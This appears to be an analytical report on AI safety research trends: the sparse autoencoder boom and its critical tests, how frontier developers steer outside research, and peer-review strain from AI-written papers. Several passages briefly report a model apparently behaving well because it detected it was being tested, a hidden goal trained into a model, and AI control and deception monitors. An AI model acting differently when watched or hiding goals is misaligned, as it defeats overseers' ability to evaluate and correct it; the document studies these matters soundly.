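| Interpretability of features | 0.90 | 0.87 |
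| Detecting concepts | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Making targeted edits | 0.72 | 0.73 |

The partly random SAEs did learn something. One version let each direction turn by up to 37 degrees from its random start, enough to pick up some real structure. Still, the differences in score were small, so a good score on these measures is weak evidence that an SAE's features are real.

Many groups could have run a similar check in 2024, because each of these SAEs took about 12 hours to train on a single high-end processor. Korznikov and colleagues posted theirs in February 2026, more than two years after the first papers.

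### How did SAEs compare with simpler methods?

A few teams had reported disappointing results by late 2024, for example when they used SAEs to remove dangerous knowledge from a model. The large comparisons with simpler methods came in 2025.

Most of them tested probing, in which researchers train a simple classifier to detect a concept from a model's activations. The usual classifier, a linear probe, takes a weighted sum of the activations. An SAE probe uses the strengths of SAE features instead. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni et al., 2025) compared the two kinds of probe on 113 tasks, such as telling whether a name belongs to a basketball player. It also tried tasks with few examples, unbalanced classes or incorrect labels.

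Peng and colleagues report that SAE features added no predictive power in any of these settings. Google DeepMind's team interpreted the same results slightly more favourably, noting that SAE probes occasionally performed better when many labels were wrong or, possibly, when data were scarce.

Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues (2025), whose results Peng and colleagues summarise, compared SAEs with simpler methods on 500 concepts. Four simple methods, including a linear probe and asking a language model, were better than an SAE at detecting whether a text contained a concept. Wu and colleagues also tested steering, which means changing a model's output in a chosen direction. For instance, they might ask the model where to visit today and try to make it mention the Golden Gate Bridge in a fluent and relevant answer. Another language model judged the answers. Asking for the concept in the prompt worked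 better than strengthening an SAE feature, and so did retraining the model on examples.

Heap and colleagues tested whether SAEs could appear to work on language models that had learned nothing. They trained SAEs on models with random weights and had another model describe each feature and predict when it would be active. In several settings, these features scored about as well as features from trained models.

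*The Sparse Autoencoders bubble has popped, but they are still promising*, a blog post by an interpretability researcher, suggests that the automated descriptions are at fault and may improve as language models do. If so, the result reflects a problem with how researchers graded SAEs more than with SAEs themselves. But those grades had also been part of the evidence that SAEs worked.

### Why did Google DeepMind cut back?

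Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2025), of Google DeepMind's interpretability team, wanted to know whether SAEs could do anything useful better than existing methods. They chose to test them on detecting harmful requests, even when users disguised the requests with jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting past a model's safeguards. They trained probes on 4,046 prompts and tested them on 3,850 prompts from other datasets, including kinds of jailbreak the probes hadn't seen.

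They expected SAE probes to do well on the new prompts, because a probe that used only a few meaningful features should be less likely to rely on accidental patterns in the training data. But the linear probe scored 0.999, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance, and the best single SAE feature did worse. Combining five or more features closed most of the gap, but these probes still lost more accuracy on unfamiliar prompts than the linear probe did.

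SAEs did help the team find a flaw in the training data. By looking at the most useful features, the team noticed that only the harmless prompts contained questions, so a probe could have scored well just by detecting question marks. The team fixed the data before the final comparison, which probably helped the linear probe too. The published gap may therefore exaggerate the SAEs' disadvantage, though the team thought it could have found the problem in other ways.

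Smith and colleagues attributed their change of direction to this test, the other negative results and the shortage of convincing successes. They did not abandon SAEs, and recommended that future work focus on understanding and fixing their limitations instead of improving reconstruction.

The tests by Kantamneni, Wu and Google DeepMind all used Gemma 2 models. Their agreement is a little less informative than it looks, because a weakness specific to SAEs for those models could affect all three.

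### What do defenders of SAEs say?

Peng and colleagues argue that most of the negative tests used SAEs for the wrong task. If researchers already know which concept they want, they can collect examples and train a probe. An SAE is more useful when they don't know what to look for, because it provides a list of candidate concepts. In one study, researchers used SAEs to suggest which topics make people click on news headlines. At Anthropic, Jack Lindsey and colleagues used a method closely related to SAEs to trace how a model produces its answers, and found signs that the model plans ahead when writing a rhyming poem.

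Peng and colleagues drew this distinction after seeing the results, so we should expect it to fit those results. Later evidence also supports it. In a 2026 benchmark that Lamsiyah and colleagues discuss, researchers steered a model to answer in a chosen language, which is a known concept. A simple method using the average difference between activations scored 84.5, while the same approach with SAE features scored 42.3. The two methods acted on different layers, which might explain part of the gap.

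SAEs also need to be compared with simple methods when they are used for discovery. In one experiment, SAEs helped researchers uncover a goal that others had secretly trained into a model. But Sam Marks, one of the researchers behind the experiment, later wrote that searching the training data by meaning had also worked well.

Marks also objected to how Google DeepMind interpreted its probing test. He argued that even a perfect SAE might not produce better classifiers than a linear probe. In his view, the test examined whether classifiers generalise better when they depend on a few understandable concepts, so a negative result should lower people's expectations of interpretability in general. Nanda replied that the size of the gap suggested the SAEs had failed to find the right concepts, and that he had also changed his mind because of several other failures and known defects.

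### What happened after 2025?

In late 2025, Nanda, Engels and colleagues wrote in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that their team had stopped trying to reverse-engineer whole models. Instead, they would choose problems that matter for safety, measure progress on related tasks they could already test, and try simple methods first.

Their main example came from Anthropic, which tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 for bad behaviour and found none, apparently because the model had detected that it was being tested. Lindsey's team took the difference between the model's activations on prompts about being tested and those on prompts about talking to a real user, and subtracted it while the model ran. The rate of bad behaviour rose to about 8%. SAEs did no better than this simple method, despite years of work on finding cleaner directions.

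Researchers kept publishing on SAEs after a leading safety team had cut back. In Lamsiyah and colleagues' selection, studies on speech and on models that combine text with images or sound rose from 1 in 2025 to 11 in 2026. The share of studies mainly about SAE design fell from 5 of 18 in 2024 to 10 of 66 in 2026. Publication delays probably explain some of these changes, but they also suggest that SAEs were spreading to new uses.

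Lamsiyah and colleagues give advice close to what Peng and colleagues and Google DeepMind had concluded in 2025. They recommend starting with a linear probe to detect a known concept, and comparing SAEs with simpler steering methods before training one. They see a stronger case for SAEs when researchers want a reusable list of features to explore.

### Did researchers follow others beyond their evidence?

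In late 2023 the evidence for sparse autoencoders (SAEs) was thin but public. Two teams had independently found interpretable features, and Bricken and colleagues had put all of theirs online, so a newcomer could judge them directly. In an information cascade, researchers see only what others chose. Bricken and colleagues had also tried other ways of dealing with superposition and explained why they rejected them. The possible benefit was large enough that a researcher could reasonably have started working on SAEs even while expecting them to fail.

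By mid-2024 this defence is weaker. Nanda and colleagues say they made "significant tactical errors" and, in the six months after *Towards Monosemanticity*, learned little about whether SAEs could provide an interpretable account of a model. In a December talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) said that his team had some mediocre measures of reconstruction and tried to improve them without knowing whether this helped. Continuing to work towards a shared target without evidence that it matters is close to herding, even if the original choice of topic was sound.

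Prominent people may have encouraged the rush. The blog post *The Sparse Autoencoders bubble has popped* attributes much of the excitement to Nanda's charisma and the number of young researchers he was mentoring. Students who take up a mentor's topic aren't necessarily herding, because the mentor can give them help they couldn't get elsewhere. But when one person guides many newcomers, the newcomers' choices provide little independent evidence that the topic is promising.

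Some researchers may also have followed the crowd out of SAEs, dropping them because Google DeepMind did, without looking at the tests. The blog post calls Google DeepMind's announcement the turning point. Its author now meets people who say that SAEs don't work and imply that he should study something else, which he considers an overcorrection.

All of this evidence comes from one team's account of itself and one observer's impressions. Nobody recorded what most researchers knew when they joined, so we cannot say how many were herding.

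### How much work did they repeat?

The two 2023 papers overlapped a good deal, but their agreement was useful because the claim was new and hard to verify. Some later repetition was deliberate. In early 2024 Google DeepMind tested Anthropic's technique for reviving SAE features that never become active. The technique performed worse than an older one until the team modified it. The team also tried a set of Anthropic's training suggestions and adopted only one. This replication wasn't wasted, because other groups could then skip the remaining suggestions.

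The clearest unplanned overlap was among the critics. Around the start of 2025, at least three teams were independently comparing SAE probes with linear probes, and Smith and colleagues noted the similarity between Kantamneni's analysis and their own. Each team used different data, so their combined results made a stronger case than any one team's. With only one team, it would have been harder to rule out an unlucky choice of task or badly trained SAEs.

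The survey counts can't show how much other work was redundant, because they group studies by subject and leave out abandoned projects and SAEs that teams trained only for their own use.

### Which alternatives did they neglect?

Researchers had used linear probes on language models for about a decade, but SAE researchers neglected to compare SAEs with them. As a result, much of the work on new SAE designs came before anyone knew whether SAEs could compete with a method that takes minutes to train.

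Individual neurons may also have deserved more attention. The first SAE papers presented them as poor units for understanding a model. But Lamsiyah and colleagues cite a 2025 paper reporting that some of a model's built-in components are nearly as interpretable as SAE features, and a 2026 paper finding that small groups of neurons can account for some of a model's computations.

Lee Sharkey, a co-author of the paper by Cunningham and colleagues, moved with his group from SAEs to a method that breaks down a model's weights instead of its activations. This meant that researchers were still pursuing another approach, as Kitcher would have wanted. It is unknown whether such alternatives would have produced better results if more people had worked on them.

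### Would fewer teams have found the limits as quickly?

A large group of research teams should find a method's flaws quickly if the teams check different things. Suppose each team has a 5% chance each month of comparing the popular method with a simple alternative. If the teams act independently, the first comparison takes seven months on average with three teams, but only about a month and a half with twenty. If all the teams copy one another's measurements, adding more teams hardly helps.

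The large SAE comparisons came about a year and a half after the first papers. Most needed only modest resources. Nanda and colleagues believe they would have learned faster if they had tested SAEs on practical tasks from the start, and a few teams doing the same might well have found the main problems in 2024.

They would have had a harder time convincing others, though. In early 2024 a supporter could have blamed a negative result on small models, poor designs or bad training. The crowd's work on scaling and better designs made those excuses less plausible, and freely available SAEs made the tests easier to run. So the rush probably delayed the first serious test but made its results more conclusive.

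To check this, researchers would need a similar method that attracted as many people but was tested against simple baselines from the start. Pragmatic interpretability could eventually provide a partial comparison. *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* (2025) estimates that 30 to 60 full-time equivalents work on it, and Nanda and colleagues have publicly encouraged others to join. If newcomers adopt the approach because a famous team did, they may be herding again, but they should find out sooner if a method fails.

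That depends on their choosing good tasks. *The pragmatic interpretability trap*, a forum post, criticises the approach for judging tools by a chosen score, and Nanda and colleagues acknowledge the danger. Their example is a lie detector that catches a model only when it openly states that it should lie. The detector could score perfectly on a test full of these statements and still miss every careful deception.

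## How far do frontier developers set the topics of outside safety research?

Anthropic's papers prompted much of the work on sparse autoencoders, and Google DeepMind's free models and tools made it easier for outsiders to join in. Companies may steer outside research on other safety topics in the same way. But outsiders could also arrive at the companies' topics on their own, because they have read the same evidence or rely on the same funders.

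### What does Anthropic want others to study?

In January 2025, Anthropic posted *Recommendations for Technical AI Safety Research Directions*, a list of open problems for researchers who want to reduce the risk of an AI catastrophe. The list's stated purpose is to suggest work that people can do now and that will help developers make future systems safe.

| Area | One problem on the list |
|---|---|
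| Evaluating capabilities | Measuring whether a system can do original research |
| Evaluating alignment | Judging whether a model that behaves well in tests would also do so in unfamiliar, high-stakes settings |
| Understanding a model's reasoning | Finding out when a model's written reasoning shows how it really reached its answer |
| AI control | Using one AI system to monitor another that might try to do harm |
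| Scalable oversight (supervising systems that may outperform their supervisors) | Training a model when human graders make mistakes it could learn to exploit |
| Adversarial robustness | Measuring how much real harm a jailbreak makes possible |
| Other | Making a model forget dangerous knowledge, and preventing harm from many interacting AI agents |

Members of Anthropic's alignment team each described problems they thought important, then grouped them by area. They call the result a "tasting menu", not a complete list. Anthropic works on some of the problems itself but says it lacks the capacity for many others. The list includes no offer of funding or coordination.

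Nobody knows how many projects the list has prompted. Citations are a poor guide, because a researcher can take an idea from a blog post without citing it. Most of the topics were also already popular, so a new paper on jailbreaks is weak evidence of the list's influence. That influence would be easier to detect for the more unusual suggestions. For example, Anthropic proposes automatically detecting inputs that a strong model understands and a weak one doesn't, and says that, as far as it knows, nobody has explored this. Several papers on that problem in the following year would be good evidence that people had used the list.

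A competition can show more clearly that a company can attract people to a problem. Google DeepMind held one for new methods of unlearning, the removal of particular knowledge from a trained model. More than a thousand teams entered, according to *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024). The number of entries doesn't show how many teams kept working on unlearning afterwards, or what they would have done otherwise.

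### Papers, tools and money

Companies also influence outsiders through prominent papers. In 2023 OpenAI researchers trained GPT-4 on answers from the much weaker GPT-2, to simulate people supervising an AI system more capable than they are. Other researchers took up the idea, and just over a year later Anthropic's list encouraged more work on it.

*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) compared papers on generative AI from five companies and six American universities. The company papers averaged 78 citations each and the university papers 22. However, researchers also cite papers that have no effect on what they choose to study.

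Free models and tools make some topics easier to study than others. Outside teams could test SAEs on Google DeepMind's Gemma 2 models without training the SAEs themselves, while researchers studying a different method might have had to build equivalent tools first.

Companies can also organise or pay for outside work directly. Anthropic had run an initiative to encourage new evaluations of AI capabilities before it published the list. Companies hire fellows on temporary contracts too, and Glass.ai included these fellows in its count of safety staff.

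But the largest philanthropic funder may have more influence over research topics than any company's grants do. In a public tracker of AI safety papers, 120 papers credit Open Philanthropy and 10 credit the next most common philanthropic funder. Open Philanthropy (2025) published its own list of 21 research areas, starred its favourites, and encouraged applicants to avoid some areas. Jailbreaks were starred and were also on Anthropic's list, so a researcher who began studying them in 2025 could have been following Anthropic, Open Philanthropy's funding, or neither.

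The influence of developers is hard to separate from that of grantmakers. In Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, attributes the surge in mechanistic interpretability to "the sentiments of Anthropic leadership and associated grantmakers". He may be right, but he combines the two causes and doesn't estimate the effect of either. Transformer, an online publication about AI, is itself connected to this funding through its main backer, Open Philanthropy, which now calls itself Coefficient Giving.

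### Mentors and jobs

Company researchers supervise many projects that they don't lead. In the same tracker, Google DeepMind is the main institution behind 42 papers but appears on 107, partly because its staff co-write or mentor other people's work. MATS, the training programme, is the main institution behind the most papers, with 48. Strauss and colleagues found surprisingly little co-authorship between companies and universities, so much of this mentoring probably happens through programmes like MATS.

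A mentor can influence a newcomer's choice of topic more than a published list of research topics can, because the mentor helps choose the question, suggests methods and may later write a reference. The young researchers Neel Nanda mentored during the rush into sparse autoencoders may be an example.

The prospect of a job at a frontier developer may influence the choice of topic even among people who have never met anyone who works there. Transformer reports that the average stipend for a computer science doctorate is about a fifth of the median salary of OpenAI's technical staff. David Krueger, a professor at the University of Montreal, told Transformer that many researchers feel they must join industry to work on the most advanced models. A student who hopes to be hired has a reason to pick a topic that a company's safety team already values. This influence seems plausible, but neither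 the salary gap nor Krueger's remark shows how many students have changed topics in the hope of being hired.

### What did company researchers leave out?

In September 2024, Delaney and colleagues reported on what Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI had published about developing AI safely. They wanted to help governments and philanthropists avoid paying for work that the companies would do anyway. They found 80 papers from January 2022 to July 2024 and sorted them into nine approaches.

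The largest group, with 31 papers, was about making better use of human feedback in training. Mechanistic interpretability had 19, robustness 10 and safety evaluations 9. The remaining 11 papers covered power-seeking, honesty, unlearning, safety by design, and model organisms (models that researchers train to misbehave so they can study the result). Multi-agent safety and AI control had no papers.

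Delaney and colleagues also asked whether each approach would improve a company's reputation, help it comply with regulation or make its products more useful. They identified three gaps that companies had little reason to fill:

- Model organisms had one paper. A company that shows its models can learn to deceive people might alarm the public, encourage regulation or increase its legal liability.
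- Multi-agent safety had none. When several companies' systems cause an accident together, it may be unclear which company is to blame.
- Safety by design, which includes attempts to prove mathematically that a system is safe, had two. It is a long-term bet that would probably not improve current products.

For this count, Delaney and colleagues searched the companies' websites and a preprint server, but they included papers from the server only if the title contained certain words and the first author was from one of the companies. They acknowledge that this method missed relevant Google DeepMind work on how AI agents cooperate. *IAPS mapping technical safety research at AI companies*, a forum post about the study, calls counting papers "crude" because it doesn't account for their quality and leaves out valuable work in other forms.

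Companies also do research that they don't publish. A former OpenAI employee described the company's review process to Transformer as an "enormous apparatus" of policy, communications and legal staff, and said that it affected which projects people were willing to start. Outsiders who take their topics from company papers may therefore miss topics that are absent from those papers for commercial reasons.

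### What has changed since 2024?

An outside group influenced a developer's priorities in the case of AI control. Delaney and colleagues knew of only one paper explicitly about control, in which researchers at Redwood Research, a non-profit, set out the approach. They predicted that companies would adopt it if outsiders showed that it was promising. Four months later, control was one of the main areas on Anthropic's list, which cited the Redwood researchers' work.

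Anthropic's list also included multi-agent safety, one of the three gaps. This shows that its staff thought the topic important, but not that they had started working on it. The list had no separate heading for safety by design. The British government's research agency ARIA had already put £59 million into that approach, so outsiders could seek support elsewhere.

Strauss and colleagues followed company papers until March 2025 and included work on the effects of AI products after release, which Delaney and colleagues had left out. They found that companies increasingly concentrated on alignment and testing, while research on ethics and bias came almost entirely from universities. Company researchers wrote 8 papers on misinformation, and university researchers wrote 53. If companies had given the subject the same share of their generative-AI papers as universities did, they would have written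 about 23.

These differences suggest that companies don't simply set the agenda for universities. But both groups neglected several risks from products in use. Strauss and colleagues counted papers on eight subjects, including misinformation, medicine, finance and copyright, which together made up 4% of company papers and 6% of university papers. Universities might be following the companies, but Strauss and colleagues emphasise that outsiders rarely see data about how people use AI products. The counts are rough because they depend on keywords. A paper counted as medical only if its title or abstract contained a term such as "hospital" or "clinician", so a study that mentioned only "patients" would have been missed.

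### How much influence does industry have over AI research?

There is more evidence about AI research in general. MIT IDE's *The Growing Influence of Industry in AI Research* introduces a 2023 *Science* article in which Nur Ahmed, Muntasir Wahed and Neil Thompson argue that industry increasingly dominates the field's computing power, data and skilled researchers. In 2004, 21% of new AI PhD graduates from North American universities went into industry, and by 2020 almost 70% did. The share of papers at leading AI conferences with at least one industry co-author rose from 22% in 2000 to 38% in 2020.

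Direct funding is less common. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (Gnewuch and Ruas, 2025) examined the acknowledgements of about 49,800 papers from ten leading conferences. The share that credited industry funding rose from 4% in 2016 to 11% in 2020, then fell to 9% in 2022. These figures are lower bounds, since authors don't always name their funders. Of the industry-funded papers from 2018 to 2022, 12% were highly cited, compared with 4% of those with public or non-profit funding and 2% of those with none.

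A company could produce many highly cited papers without spreading many ideas. Giziński, Kaczyńska and colleagues (2023), in *Big Tech influence over AI research revisited*, therefore tracked how phrases passed from one paper's abstract to another's. They calculated two probabilities for each phrase:

- the sticking factor, the chance that a paper uses the phrase if it cites an earlier paper that used it
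- the sparking factor, the chance that a paper uses the phrase if it cites no such paper

Suppose 200 papers cite earlier work that uses the phrase "activation monitoring", and 60 of them also use the phrase. Of 10,000 papers that don't cite such work, 50 use it. The sticking factor is then 30% and the sparking factor 0.5%, so the phrase is 60 times as common among papers that cite such work.

Giziński and colleagues compared the same phrases across groups and found that citing papers were more likely to reuse a phrase if the cited paper came from a large technology company. But the most contagious phrases seemed to be spread evenly among companies, universities and collaborations between them. They concluded that the usual account of dominance by large technology companies is "oversimplified".

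Their method can't fully separate influence from agreement, because researchers often choose a topic first and then look for papers to cite. Someone who had been working on activation monitoring for a year would naturally cite a new Anthropic paper about it, and the sticking factor would rise even though Anthropic hadn't influenced their choice of topic.

### Should outsiders follow a developer's advice?

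Developers know things about their systems that outsiders would take months to learn. Anthropic's list, for instance, warns that monitors that look for signs of bad behaviour in a model's internal activity may fail on what the model itself produces, because researchers often train them on artificial examples. A doctoral student who reads this can plan the right test from the start. Research is also more likely to be used if a developer has asked for it, and even a good method may never protect anyone if no developer wants it.

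Outside researchers add little if they do what a company was about to do with more staff and better equipment. Anthropic says it is already working on some of the problems on its list but doesn't say which, so a newcomer could spend a year on one that already has a full team inside the company.

Outsiders may be most useful on topics that suit companies less. A university group has less to lose than a developer from showing that a popular model can deceive its users. Commercial incentives don't fully determine what companies study, though, since Anthropic researchers pioneered work on model organisms. Anthropic's list is about catastrophic risks, so a newcomer who treated it as a guide to all AI safety research would miss most of the product risks that Strauss and colleagues describe.

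Companies may also directly influence a shrinking share of the field. In the tracker of safety papers, 5 of the 9 papers from 2019 were linked to a recognised safety organisation or funder, compared with 150 of the 954 from 2026. Most new authors therefore have no obvious tie to the established community, though they may still read company papers and use company models.

### How could someone tell influence from agreement?

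If Anthropic's list changed what people studied, papers on its topics should have increased faster after January 2025 than papers on similar topics that it left out. Suppose papers on the listed topics rose from 40 a year to 100, while papers on comparable topics rose from 40 to 80. The list could then account for about 20 of the 60 extra papers, or fewer if the listed topics had already been growing faster in 2024.

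Papers that appeared within a few weeks of the list shouldn't count as evidence of its influence, because work on them must have started before it came out. Open Philanthropy's list came out in the same year, so topics on only one of the two lists would be the most informative.

Looking at a single release can hide a developer's earlier influence. The two teams that published on sparse autoencoders in 2023 worked independently, but both had built on an earlier Anthropic paper. Someone who checked only the 2023 dates would have seen independent agreement.

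Small details can also be evidence of influence. Two teams might both decide to study deception because it is obviously important, but they are much less likely to independently choose the same model, unusual definition and test questions. If outside papers copied such details from a company's paper, their authors probably used it as a starting point, although they might have chosen the topic before they read it.

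Researchers could better test mentors' influence by comparing applicants whom the MATS training programme narrowly accepted with those it narrowly rejected. The two groups should have similar abilities and interests, so if the accepted applicants were much more likely to work on the company mentors' topics two years later, the programme would probably be the reason.

It would also help to study cases where a company drops a topic for reasons unrelated to the evidence, much as Azoulay and colleagues used the deaths of leading scientists. Google DeepMind published disappointing results on SAEs when it cut back its work on them, so outsiders who left the topic could have been responding to either. OpenAI's decision in 2024 to disband its Superalignment team, which worked on supervising highly capable AI systems, may be a better test. If outside work on the team's topics then slowed without any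 new negative results, that work had probably depended on OpenAI's interest. The test is still imperfect because Jan Leike, who had co-led the team, continued this kind of research at Anthropic.

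## Can review and mentorship keep up?

When a field grows at a steady rate, the share of its people with enough experience to judge papers or train others stays constant, as in the earlier mentor example. That share falls when growth speeds up.

Suppose it takes four years to become a good reviewer, and again everyone enters as a beginner and nobody leaves. In a field growing 20% a year, 48% of people are good reviewers. If growth jumps to 68%, the number of good reviewers still rises by only 20% a year for the next four years, because everyone who will become one in that time has already joined. Their share of the field falls to 34% after one year and 13% after four.

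The International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a leading machine-learning conference, has recently grown at about these rates. Reviewers assess its papers, area chairs weigh the reviews and recommend decisions, and senior area chairs supervise the area chairs. The figures come from the fact sheet ICLR (2026) issued after its 2026 meeting.

| | 2025 | 2026 | Change | Submissions per person, 2025 | Submissions per person, 2026 |
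|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Submissions | 11,603 | 19,525 | +68% | – | – |
| Reviewers | 18,325 | 21,674 | +18% | 0.63 | 0.90 |
| Area chairs | 823 | 1,634 | +99% | 14 | 12 |
| Senior area chairs | 71 | 79 | +11% | 163 | 247 |

The organisers found enough area chairs to give each one fewer papers than the year before. But at least 811 of the 1,634 can't have served at ICLR 2025, which had only 823 area chairs. The group that supervised the area chairs hardly grew.

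The list of reviewers also overstates how many people wrote reviews. In their retrospective on the 2026 conference, ICLR's organisers counted 76,139 reviews from 18,054 people, or about 4.2 each. About one in six listed reviewers therefore submitted no reviews, although some may never have been assigned a paper.

The next ICLR may be much larger. Hiemstra (2026) wrote on social media that ICLR 2027 had received 60,000 submissions, and shared a screenshot of a post claiming that this was more than in all previous years combined. The 60,000 figure is unofficial. His description of the screenshot also gives 55,972 submissions for 2026. That is nearly three times the official count, and is probably the combined total for all years since 2013. If 60,000 is right, ICLR would need about 55,000 active reviewers to give each paper as many reviews as in 2026 without increasing reviewers' workloads.

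### What gets through?

Suppose a conference receives 1,000 papers, half of them sound. Its reviewers accept 80% of the sound papers and 20% of the unsound ones, or 400 sound papers and 100 unsound ones. Then another 1,000 papers arrive, all unsound, and the reviewers remain just as accurate. They accept 200 of the new papers, so only 400 of the 700 accepted papers are sound.

| | Half of submissions sound | A quarter of submissions sound |
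|---|---|---|
| Papers accepted | 50% | 35% |
| Accepted papers that are sound | 80% | 57% |
| Papers on which two independent committees would disagree | 32% | 32% |
| Accepted papers that a second committee would reject | 32% | 46% |

An accepted paper is now more than twice as likely to be unsound, even though the lower acceptance rate makes the conference look stricter. To bring the share of accepted papers that are sound back to 80%, reviewers would have to accept only 7% of unsound papers instead of 20%. They are more likely to get worse under the extra load. If they accept 70% of sound papers and 30% of unsound ones, only 44% of accepted papers are sound.

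ICLR's acceptance rate fell from 32% to 27% between 2025 and 2026, while the number of accepted papers rose by 45%. The rate could have fallen because submissions got worse or because reviewers became stricter, and we can't tell which from the rate alone.

Conference organisers can measure consistency by giving the same papers to two committees that don't communicate. They should look at more than the overall rate of disagreement, as the last two rows of the table show. In the example, that rate stays at 32% because each committee is as accurate as before, but a growing share of the accepted papers got in by luck.

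Two committees can disagree about a paper without either making a mistake. ICLR's organisers say that reviewers judge both whether a paper's claims are correct and whether its findings matter, and they call the second judgement "entirely subjective," so two careful committees could agree that a paper is correct but disagree about whether it matters. They could also both wrongly conclude that its claims are correct if neither checks the code.

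During reviewing for ICLR 2026, someone exploited a flaw in the reviewing website and released the names of authors, reviewers and area chairs. People then began threatening reviewers and trying to arrange better scores. The organisers reset the scores to what they had been before authors replied and gave every paper a new area chair. According to ICLR, acceptance followed the reviewers' opinions much as in earlier years. This is reassuring about the conference as a whole, but the original chairs could have accepted the same share of papers at each score and still chosen different ones.

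### More people or more papers each?

A field can submit more papers because it has more researchers or because each researcher writes more. ICLR's organisers say much of machine learning's growth came before AI tools could do a substantial part of the research. Both causes have contributed since then, and submissions to arXiv, the public server where many AI researchers post preprints, give a rough idea of the timing.

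Monthly submissions to arXiv grew by nearly 10% a year between September 2016 and September 2024, from 9,869 to 20,569 (Boboris, 2026, *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, arXiv's notice about its new limits). They rose 30% over the next year, to 26,646 in September 2025 (RMF24, *Upadek cennego archiwum. Naukowcy tracą kontrolę na rzecz AI?*), and 51% the year after, to 40,363 in September 2026 (Boboris, 2026).

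If the old rate had continued after 2024, arXiv would have received about 25,000 papers in September 2026. Chatbots account for only part of the other 15,000 or so, since AI research has also attracted more people and money. However, Boboris says open-access repositories are seeing a sharp rise in submissions per author, which new researchers alone would not cause. The increase is also uneven, with submissions to arXiv's artificial-intelligence section growing more than sixfold in two years, according to The Insider.

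September may be unusual, so a forecast based on that month alone would probably overstate the year's growth. Submissions for January to September 2026 were 30% higher than in the same months of 2025, according to Xataka's *El mayor repositorio científico del mundo ha colapsado tras recibir 40.000 pre-prints* (2026).

AI-written papers can take longer to check than weak papers used to. arXiv's moderators don't review papers in depth, but they screen out unsuitable ones. The research institute Data & Society describes moderators who once skimmed ten to fifteen abstracts a day and now face papers with polished prose, many citations and no meaning. Moderators could reject many bad papers at a glance when such papers were usually badly written, but now they have to read further.

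About 20% of submissions to ICLR 2026 had no author qualified to review, judging by the list of people who served. ICLR's organisers say that a quarter of these papers failed an initial check and never went to full review. The rest were accepted at about half the rate of papers with an author on the programme committee.

The organisers call many of these papers excellent, and about 60% came from authors who had submitted no other paper of this kind. The figures are approximate. A quarter of 20% of the official total would be about 980 papers, but the retrospective lists only 779 rejections without full review for the whole conference, so the two counts may not cover the same submissions.

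AI tools also make it easier to submit the same work more than once. ICLR's organisers knew of possible cases in 2026 in which authors submitted several slightly reworded versions of one paper without disclosing it. Each extra version would take up several reviewers' time and add nothing to what the field knows.

### AI-written papers at an interpretability workshop

The Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop, a meeting held alongside larger machine-learning conferences, shows the same pressures in a part of AI safety research. It received 143 submissions in 2024, 320 in 2025 and 801 in 2026, and the last increase took seven months. In August 2026 its organisers published an analysis of how much of the submitted text AI had written.

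They ran every paper and review through Pangram, a commercial detector of AI-written text. They divided each paper into short passages, counted a passage as AI-written if it scored above 0.75, and used the share of such passages as the paper's score. The detector analyzes writing style, so its scores don't show whether AI also ran the experiments. It could flag good research by someone who used a chatbot to improve their English.

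More than 90% of the workshop's spotlight papers, its highest category, had under a quarter of their passages flagged as AI-written. AI-detection scores rose steadily from the spotlights to the rejected papers. This is some evidence that heavily AI-written papers were worse, although reviewers may also have marked papers down because they sounded like a chatbot.

The scores of the papers rejected before review are less informative. The organisers had used the same detector to find suspicious abstracts, so many of these papers were bound to score highly. They used a separate program to find invented references. One of the organisers then read every paper that either check flagged, and they rejected 59 of the 801.

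The share of papers with a single author also rose, from 9% in 2024 to 24% in 2026, though these papers account for only a little over a quarter of the total increase in papers. The share from people who were first author on more than one submission rose from 6% to 19%, and one person was first author on six. Both groups of papers contained more AI-written text than average, but the organisers did not try to separate the effect of AI tools from the growth of the field.

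Reviewers were also using AI. The detector classified almost every 2024 review as human-written. By 2026, it flagged at least one passage in half of reviews, and the entire text in 17%.

The AI-written reviews gave heavily AI-written papers an average recommendation of 3.82, compared with 3.08 from human-written reviews. Differences in paper quality might have explained the gap, so the organisers also compared reviews of the same paper. For the 24 heavily AI-written papers with at least one review of each kind, the AI-written reviews gave scores 1.38 points higher on average.

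Twenty-four papers is a small sample, and reviewers who hand their work to a chatbot may be more lenient anyway. Still, the result fits the earlier evidence that different language models tend to make the same mistakes. A model may therefore be poor at checking an unsound argument that another model wrote. A conference that replaced missing reviewers with AI could accept more unsound papers, even if every paper received its full number of reviews.

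ICLR faced the same problem on a larger scale in 2026. It allowed reviewers to use language models but held them responsible for the result. The organisers ran two detectors on all the reviews and told area chairs which reviews both had flagged as entirely AI-written. They didn't reject these reviews automatically, because a reviewer may have used AI only to tidy up the wording of sound judgements, and detectors make mistakes.

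Invented references were easier to prove. ICLR used software to look up every paper's references in bibliographic databases, but the software often flagged real works, such as papers whose foreign titles the submitting authors had translated. ICLR therefore rejected a flagged paper only after at least three people had checked it. A false reference can be generated in seconds, but each check took time from several of the conference's most experienced people.

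### Limits on submissions

ICLR's 2027 rules allow each author at most one paper on which none of the authors is qualified to review. No author, however experienced, may appear on more than 20 papers. As before, the conference will publish all authors' names after review, including those on rejected papers. The organisers say authors who ask others to spend time reviewing a paper should be willing to put their names to it in public, whether or not it is accepted.

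The organisers say they doubt anyone can contribute meaningfully to 20 papers. They chose a high limit because junior researchers in large groups don't always control which papers their supervisor joins, and a lower limit at short notice could have put them at risk. Only a small share of authors, under 0.2%, exceeded 20 submissions in 2026, and none of them had more than 20 papers accepted.

The one-paper rule affects more people, but it probably removes a modest number of papers. In 2026, about 8% of submissions were papers without a qualified reviewer whose authors had submitted more than one such paper. Each of these authors could have kept at least one, so the rule would have removed less than 8% of submissions, which grew by 68% that year. The organisers expected such papers to be much more common in 2027, and if they were, the rule will have had a larger effect. But if 60,000 papers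 really arrived under the new limits, the limits did not come close to stopping the growth.

ICLR's organisers also acknowledge that the rule will sometimes hurt good researchers. An established scientist from another subject may count as new, and a student may have several good papers waiting because of poor reviews elsewhere. Newcomers also have a reason to offer authorship to a qualified reviewer who contributed nothing to the paper. The organisers believe leaving the system unchanged would burden far more people.

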